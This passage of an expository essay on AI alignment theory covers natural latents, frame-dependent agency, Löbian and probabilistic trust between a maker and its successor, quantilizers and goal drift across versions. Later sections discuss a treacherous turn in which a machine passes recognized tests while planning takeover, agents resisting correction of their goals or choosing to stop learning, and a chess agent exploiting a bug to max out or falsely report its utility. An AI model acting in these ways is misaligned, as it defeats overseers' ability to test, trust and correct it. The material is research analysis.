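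### One mouse divided three ways

The theorem also assumes that both observers divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture parts separated in time or space, but the theorem works for any division the observers agree on. For a gas in a closed box, the choice of division often makes little difference.

The choice matters more for an animal. Suppose each mouse in a population has a lifelong preference for either cheese or seeds, and a lifelong tendency to turn left or right that shows only in mazes. A mouse may also be calm or alarmed, and this mood lasts about an hour. The three properties are independent, and an hour's behavior reveals all of them if it includes time in a maze. The table shows the natural latent for three ways of dividing a mouse's behavior.

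| Division | The two observables | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| By time | An hour in and out of a maze this week, and another next week | Food preference and turning tendency |
| By context | Half an hour in a maze, then half an hour in the open | Food preference and mood |
| By body part | The front legs and the hind legs during one stride | Speed and direction |

The first latent excludes mood because mood doesn't last a week, and the second excludes turning tendency because it doesn't show in the open. The third excludes food preference because a single stride doesn't reveal which food the mouse is after. Given the mouse's speed and direction, the movements of its legs have almost nothing else in common. An observer who divided mice only by body part would find moving objects without finding any goals.

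One might therefore define a goal as whatever remains in the latent under many divisions. Food preference appears in the first two rows of the table, while turning tendency and mood each appear in only one. This definition would have to exclude division by body part. The theorem does not justify that exclusion, so the justification has to come from the concept of a goal, which concerns what a system does across situations.

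This kind of dependence doesn't make the latents subjective. Each row of the table is a fact about the mice, and any two observers who choose the same division and make the same predictions will find equivalent latents. Similarly, it can be a fact that a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground.

### Frames of reference

David Abel and colleagues apply this vocabulary to agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. They argue that, for each of these four properties, an observer must make an arbitrary choice before judging whether a system has it. The four choices together make up a *reference frame*.

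They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A bird seems to be the source of its own flapping, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds such a source of action depends on which variables the modeler chooses.

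Even a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of calling for 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A fixed rule adapts in the sense that it may give different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense of changing how it responds to the same input.

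Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical so far, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof. Their examples are good evidence that judgments about agency vary with the frame, but weaker evidence that the choice of frame is arbitrary, since there may be good reasons to prefer some frames to others.

Naturality gives a few such reasons. All rocks share the goal of seeming to be rocks, so that goal can't explain what two batches of behavior from the same rock have in common. For the stick, the answer depends on the timescale, because the hand and the stick move together during a swing but not over a week.

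The broken thermostat is harder to exclude. If broken thermostats are stuck at different settings, the setting is a natural latent, like a rock's mass. Only a test of adaptation rules it out, and that test requires deciding which changes count. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's account could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If one frame did best for nearly every purpose, choosing it would hardly be arbitrary.

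### How finely to describe a goal

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. One of their main reasons is that any goal can have a more detailed version, and they see no general way to tell which version a system has. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

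The theorem about mediators partly answers this question, though nobody seems to have applied it here. Suppose two batches of a mouse's behavior each include choices between cheddar and seeds, and the mouse's preference between them is a natural latent. An observer then adds choices between cheddar and mozzarella to both batches. Either enlarged batch still reveals the old preference because it contains the old batch, so any latent that explains everything the enlarged batches share must determine that preference. A more detailed description therefore adds to the old one without contradicting it, and how detailed it gets depends on which contexts the observer includes.

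Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal need not be fully represented inside the system. A mouse may find cheese in a maze by looking for something yellow, and an astronaut may head for the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. This is a problem for anyone who looks for goals only inside a system, but less of one for an account based on latents of behavior, since an observer can put something yellow and inedible in the maze and see what the mouse does.

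Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. But many different sets of weights can compute the same function, so this result is weak evidence that the networks' goals can't be identified. The networks' outputs on a few test inputs might have been enough to show which task each had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

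### A mistaken picture of choice

Byrnes (2026) makes a different objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks people's intuitive concepts of agency, empowerment and manipulation are simple, but only within a false picture of how people choose.

Someone watching a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of the friend's hand, but can predict that the friend will drink the coffee. According to Byrnes, people treat this unpredictability as a property of the friend, and the friend's wanting as an uncaused cause. On this view, people are empowered when what they will happens, and manipulated when their actions trace back to someone else's will. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the act to Bob's will rather than hers. But wants do have causes, and the better an observer can predict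 someone, the less of that person's behavior is left for an uncaused will to explain.

One possible reply is that temperature also depends on ignorance, since an observer who could track every molecule wouldn't need it. Abram Demski has suggested a similarly observer-dependent definition of agency, *Vingean agency*, in which a system is an agent for observers who can predict its results better than its actions. Byrnes allows that this could be made rigorous but says it doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips who pursues them cleverly is still an agent by this definition. Likewise, natural latents might identify paperclips as the person's present goal, but they wouldn't show whether the person acquired it in an acceptable way.

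A reader replied that much of the ordinary picture can be kept. In control theory, a system controls for a quantity if it pushes an error signal toward zero, which requires no uncaused will. Byrnes answered that a well-defined concept can capture many of the associations of a muddled one, and that arguing about whether the muddled concept was "really" the well-defined one all along is pointless.

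Byrnes and Wentworth disagree about how minds work. Wentworth argued that a general problem-solver probably passes subproblems to other parts of itself, and that these parts must avoid overwriting one another's goals, so there may be a natural form of non-manipulation that any such mind has to discover. Byrnes doubts that the parts are so separate. Someone drying a wet sweater before going out still remembers that they want to look nice, so they don't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth replied that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and lose track of its purpose. Studies of how brains and AI systems handle subgoals could help settle the disagreement.

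### Minds with different architectures

The reader who doubted that love and humor are natural concepts for every mind had the same doubt about any abstraction that depends on a mind's architecture. The concept of an agent could be one of these. Another reader, commenting on Byrnes's essay, suggested that people evolved an ability to recognize animals and other people, and that this ability is prone to false alarms because missing a threat is worse. This could explain why lightning seems to want something.

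A mind without that ability could still work out a system's goals, just as someone who never finds puns funny can learn to predict who will laugh at them. The theorem about mediators doesn't depend on how a mind is built. But a goal might be such a complicated function of the mind's own variables that it never has reason to compute it. Architecture may therefore affect which concepts a mind finds easy to use, even if it doesn't affect which ones it could express in principle.

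Whether very different minds come to use the concept of a goal is an empirical question. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a way to study whether minds converge on the same concepts in general. Researchers would train networks with different architectures on images or video of physical systems and look for similarities in what the networks represent. Wentworth says this work is much less developed than the study of the physical systems themselves.

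### Natural kinds

Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it reflects how the world is and not just the interests of the people who use it. Someone can deny that "agent" is a natural kind and still find the word useful as shorthand for other facts, such as how a system maintains its boundary, processes information and models itself. Derek Parfit similarly thought that personal identity consisted only of physical and psychological connections.

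One reason for denying that agency is a natural kind is the worry that the utility maximizer would be its ideal form. People and animals would then look like failed utility maximizers, and advanced AI systems might seem bound to become more like one. But a person may have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer without considering them equally good. Such a person can avoid exploitation by refusing any career change that isn't a clear improvement.

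This is a reasonable criticism of treating utility maximization as the ideal, but other concepts of agency don't assume that ideal. The two conditions for a natural latent don't require a system to rank every pair of outcomes. If a person's incomplete preferences last from one batch of behavior to the next, they can be part of the latent just as a complete ranking can.

Others defend agency as a natural kind by a looser standard, associated with Quine, which requires only that a category be useful in successful science. Biologists find "agent" useful, as they do "species". Someone who requires a sharp boundary may reject both terms. The two sides could agree on every fact about bacteria, firms and chess programs, and disagree only about what "natural" means.

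Under Wentworth and Lorell's technical sense of "natural", whether agency lies in the system or in the observer is partly a factual question. The factual part is whether large random groups of agents share a natural latent, as groups of dogs do. Nobody seems to have tested this with groups that mix bacteria, firms and chess programs.

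## Identifying the goals of a successor

An agent with more to do than it can manage alone may build a successor to carry on its work. *Robust Delegation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns makers that choose every detail of a successor's design but are much less intelligent than the successor. People building a very capable AI system are in this position, as is an AI system building a better one. A king preparing an heir has a milder version of the problem.

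One difficulty is that the maker may be unable to specify exactly what it wants. Another is that delegating saves no work unless the successor can act on its own, including in situations the maker wouldn't understand. MIRI adds that the successor might be malicious, and that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

The maker can't get around this by predicting what the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the reason, known as the *Vingean principle* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the maker has to reason more abstractly. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee the chess computer's moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games. *Vingean reflection* explains that this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively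 about how to do so. But they had designed the search themselves, and a maker whose successor learns its own variables has weaker grounds for such a belief.

### Trust by proof

Much of the early work on this problem assumed agents that act only on proofs. Suppose a maker and its successor both reason in the same formal system, T, and the successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The maker can't know which proofs the successor will find, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. With φ standing for "this action is safe", the maker has to prove, for every action, that

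(T proves φ) → φ

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, makes this guarantee nearly useless. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. So the maker can vouch for the successor's proof only where it could have proved the action safe directly. If T proved the guarantee for every statement, it would even prove that 0 = 1. The maker could still trust a successor that reasons from weaker assumptions, but then each generation would be weaker than the one before.

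Trusting a later self without any such reason causes a different problem. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but any day will do. If it always trusts its future self to press the button, it never has a reason to press it today. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that naive approaches in one logical model either permit this endless delay or prevent the agent from making obviously safe changes to itself. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) proved that some proof-based agents avoid both problems in environments with a particular causal structure.

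Proofs may still be useful for narrower guarantees. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each change, and argues that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. A proof can show that a successor keeps a property only if someone can state that property, and nobody knows how to do that for most goals.

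### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from this observation. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify the other in any of a specified set of ways, it wouldn't prefer to do so. Properties *tile* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

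Two agents can share a goal without trusting each other in this sense. Suppose a being that predicts people perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks an agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, the agent would like to be the kind that pays, because that is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses it $10, and an agent following either of the two most popular decision theories would refuse. The agent before the toss would therefore want to modify the agent after it, although both want only money.

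*Updateless decision theory* avoids this conflict by telling the agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove results for two versions. In one, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its payoffs depend only on its outward behavior, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later decisions to trust.

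In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time. That is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and chooses again, knowing this is its second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red and may end up with $5.

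Demski and colleagues assume that no such traps arise and that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. With a few further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know which actions it will take later. They do assume that it knows how good those actions will be, which they liken to knowing the value of a chess move before finding the move. They call their results mathematical sketches and count this assumption as a weakness. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes it and finds that errors in the agent's estimates carry over to the conclusion without growing.

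These theorems assume that the earlier and later agents have the same utility function, so they don't address the problem of a maker who isn't sure what its successor wants. Knowing a successor's goal is also different from sharing it. A chess player knows that her opponent wants to win, but she doesn't want him to. Trust doesn't require a shared goal either. A beekeeper may trust her bees and have no wish to modify them, even though they have no interest in selling honey. Natural latents are mainly relevant to knowing a successor's goal.

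### What counts as a copy

Wentworth approaches tiling differently in the 2023 version of *The Plan*. He wants a procedure that searches a low-level simulation of physics for anything that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does. He guesses that about 80 percent of the problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another, since no daughter cell matches its parent atom for atom.

Wentworth suggests asking which structures a wide variety of minds would model as a thing making copies of itself. The theory of abstraction he hopes for would identify what such minds recognize as things, and probably also what they recognize as copies. Researchers could then check the answer by looking for matching structures inside trained neural networks. He would study imperfect copying next, treating the errors as mutations and asking which altered copies spread.

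He doesn't define a copy, but natural latents suggest a partial definition. Suppose the two observables are a parent cell and its daughter some time after they separate. We can infer their shared genome and general layout from either cell. Once we know those, the positions of the molecules in one cell give us almost no information about the positions in the other. The genome and layout are therefore a natural latent over the two cells, and they are what the parent copied.

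Two sister cells also share this latent, but neither is the other's parent. An experiment could distinguish a parent and daughter from two sisters, because altering the parent's genome before it divides also alters the daughter's, while altering one sister's genome doesn't affect the other's. A definition of copying therefore seems to need causal information, as the definition of an agent did.

A more capable successor might have a different body, a different speed and a very different policy from its maker. The maker cares whether the successor shares its goal. To check this, the maker must be able to recognize its own goal in a mind that may use different variables.

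### Finding the maker's goal in the successor's model

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable supports an argument that the goal will be there to find. The argument below applies the theorem to an invented case, and nobody seems to have published such an argument for goals.

Suppose a grower is building a machine to take over her orchard. She wants either healthy trees or a heavy crop, and the machine initially assigns each goal a probability of one half. The observables are her decisions in two past seasons. In each season she chose five times between protecting the trees and increasing the crop, with the same odds as in the two-goal example, so either season alone leaves 0.043 bits of uncertainty about her goal. If the machine's model explains everything the two seasons have in common, its latents nearly determine her goal, however strange its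 variables are.

The argument has five premises:

1. The grower and the machine divide her behavior into the same two parts.
2. They assign the same probabilities to what she does in both parts.
3. The machine's latents mediate between the parts.
4. Each part alone is enough to work out her goal.
5. Her goal and the machine's latents have a joint probability distribution.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook. Her goal is a variable in her model and the latents are variables in the machine's model, but neither model specifies how they are related. She can avoid this problem by using a *reading* of her goal, which is whichever kind of choice she made more often in the first season. Both models describe that season, so both contain the reading. The machine's latents determine it to within about 0.11 bits.

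The first and third premises depend on how the machine organizes what it knows. A machine that learned about the orchard tree by tree might explain what her treatment of different trees has in common but not the connections between seasons. A machine that only has to forecast the harvest may not need to explain her behavior at all. A machine may also meet the third premise trivially by storing a full record of the first season, but it would then contain her goal only in the sense that someone could work it out from the record.

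The fourth premise depends on the grower. MIRI compares the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or its goals may make sense only within a confused picture of the world. The adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything by setting up the questions in the right way. If the grower's choices depend heavily on how her staff phrase the options, her two seasons may point to different goals, and the machine has no stable goal to find.

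Even if all five premises hold, the grower still has to find the relevant latents inside the machine and work out how her goal depends on them. The values of the resulting variable also need labels, as they do for any goal inferred from behavior. And the machine may represent her goal without pursuing it. Wentworth's preferred strategy in *The Plan* therefore has researchers look through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and then redirect the system's search toward it. This requires the system to contain a general-purpose search that they can redirect, which he regards as unproven.

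### When the successor predicts better

Agreement about probabilities is the least realistic of the five premises. People usually build a successor because they want it to predict better than they do. Even small differences between two observers' predictions can make their natural latents entirely different, as in the earlier example of the million-bit message.

The argument doesn't need full agreement, however. The theorem about mediators concerns a single probability distribution, so the grower can apply it within the machine's model. Suppose she takes a reading from each season, and the machine gives a probability of at most 2 percent that the readings differ. If the machine's latents mediate between the seasons, they leave at most about 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the first reading. The machine can otherwise predict her behavior much better than she can.

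This weaker condition fails if the machine foresees that the two readings will differ. Suppose the second season is next year and only the machine knows that a new fertilizer will soon be available that doubles the crop but slowly weakens the trees. It may expect a grower who has always protected her trees to give in and use it. The machine can then infer little about next year's reading from this year's, so the guarantee no longer holds. The grower can't notice this because she doesn't know about the fertilizer, and this is the kind of case for which she wanted a more capable successor.

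Alternatively, the grower and the machine could agree on their predictions first and let the machine learn more afterward. If its latents determine her goal with certainty under their shared beliefs, later evidence can't change that, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. But an approximate guarantee holds only on average over everything that might happen. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a drought, in which the machine's latents would reveal nothing about her goal. This possibility adds only about 0.01 bits to the average uncertainty, but once the machine learns that there is a drought, a full bit of uncertainty about her goal remains.

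### What tests leave open

The grower also needs to know which goal the finished machine pursues. She now observes the machine's choices, and its goal is a variable in her model. Her methods could equally well have produced a machine whose goal is healthy trees or one whose goal is a heavy crop.

Translation is less helpful here, because the machine's model may contain no uncertainty about its own goal. Two batches of its behavior might then be independent in that model. A constant latent would mediate between them, so the theorem would not constrain how the machine represents its goal. The grower has to rely on test results.

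In an ordinary year, both goals call for watering the trees and keeping pests away, so a thousand tests in such a year leave her with the full bit of uncertainty about which goal the machine has. A constant latent satisfies both natural latent conditions exactly over these tests, so she can't tell from the mathematics that something is missing. If the new fertilizer then comes on the market, five choices about whether to use it will reduce her uncertainty to 0.043 bits, but the machine will already be running the orchard by then.

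More varied tests would help if she could think of the right ones, but they may not if the machine can tell that it is being tested. MIRI describes a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves as intended during training while planning to take control after deployment. Suppose the machine wants a heavy crop and expects the grower to dismantle it if she finds out. Protecting the trees is then the best choice for either goal in every test that it recognizes. Redundancy fails here, as it does in an ordinary year, because both goals lead to the same act, but this time the machine's own expectations are the cause.

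Even a latent that the tests reveal may not extend to new contexts. Suppose the machine faces hard choices in unannounced tests and always favors the trees over the crop. The grower can rule out the goal of a heavy crop. But the machine might want the trees to be green and not care about their health, and in her tests the healthy trees were always the green ones. "Favors the trees" is an accurate natural latent over those tests, but it need not distinguish between wanting healthy trees and wanting green ones. Those goals could lead to different behavior if a spray could turn sick leaves green.

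This is an example of what MIRI calls *extremal Goodhart*. A target can match what someone wants under familiar conditions but stop matching it once a strong optimizer moves beyond them. The change can be sudden, and weaker optimization may give no sign of it. A more capable successor is more likely to discover the spray, so good behavior by a less capable version is only limited evidence that the successor will behave well.

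One way to reduce the risk is to keep the successor's actions close to familiar ones. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted range of actions, keeps the fraction f that look best, and picks one of them at random. If its estimates of value are off by at most c on average over the trusted range, it overestimates the value of the action it picks by at most c/f on average. If c is 0.001 and f is 0.01, that limit is 0.1. The grower could use this method without settling whether the machine's goal is healthy trees or green ones. But someone has to supply the trusted range and the error estimate. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its own successors quantilizers, so the protection might last only one generation.

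### Changes of goal between versions

So far, the machine has had one goal. Now suppose it builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. Each version keeps its maker's goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise has the other goal. Someone who knows a successor's goal still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about its maker's. Uncertainty about the first version's goal is 0.68 bits after two generations and 0.99 bits after ten, so by then the latest version's goal gives almost no information about the first one's.

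A latent that is natural across versions can contain only what the versions conserve, like the conserved component in Wentworth and Lorell's Markov chain. If every version tends the same orchard but its goal may switch between the trees and the crop, the latent across distant versions will include the orchard and leave out the goal. A maker can therefore find the goal by looking for what it and its successor have in common only if the goal almost never changes, and whether the goal changes is what the maker wanted to check.

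A better method is to infer the goal separately from each version's behavior and compare the results. With five informative choices per version, each inference is wrong about 0.9 percent of the time, and the comparison is wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. These figures assume that the same contexts distinguish the two goals for both versions. A later version with better tools might be able to get a heavy crop without harming the trees, and its choices about the old fertilizer would then reveal nothing about which goal it has.

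The comparison can detect a change of goal, but it can't show whether the change is an improvement. A switch from trees to crop looks the same as the reverse, apart from the labels. The change will usually be a loss when judged by the old goal and a gain when judged by the new one. A maker that thinks it may be wrong about its own values might not want to rely on either judgment. If values are what an agent infers from its rewards, as Wentworth and Lorell propose for people, an apparent new goal could also be a better estimate of the old one. An observer would need evidence about the rewards as well as the behavior to distinguish the two.

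### When agents keep their utility functions

A maker could avoid some of this uncertainty by building an agent that has no wish to change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent has no such wish. In one of the paper's models, an agent chooses its next utility function along with each action. Which one it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future.

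| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present policy, or in a variant the one it will have then | Encourages it |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Makes no difference |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Discourages it |

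Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the bug and then only needs to prevent anyone from reversing the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the bug because it assumes that it will go on playing as before. The realistic agent foresees that its altered self would play badly, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

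Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally according to the original utility function. This covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so it may still adopt a policy that would act badly in others. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened.

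If the grower knew that her machine was realistic, she would know whether its goal will change, but not which goal it has. If she had given it the wrong goal, it would resist her attempts to correct that goal. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want. A realistic agent of this kind would prefer to modify itself to stop learning, because its current utility function gives it no reason to want a different one.

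The theorem also requires perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose decisions can each fall short of the best by up to ε. The agent values a reward one step away at γ times its present worth, and it can gain at most one unit of utility per step. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it can lose from then on, relative to what it could have achieved, is of the order of

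min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this limit grows tenfold about every 22 steps. By step 67 it reaches 10 units, the most the agent could have gained. The limit grows because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of one unit 44 steps from now counts as less than 0.01 today, so the agent may accept a modification that leads to it. Each later version can make the same mistake about its own future.

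Imperfect knowledge does less harm. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most about 0.2 units however long it runs, because it never chooses a modification that looks worse under that utility function. Tětek and colleagues stress that their results are worst cases and that real agents may drift much more slowly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any step and that nobody corrects it.
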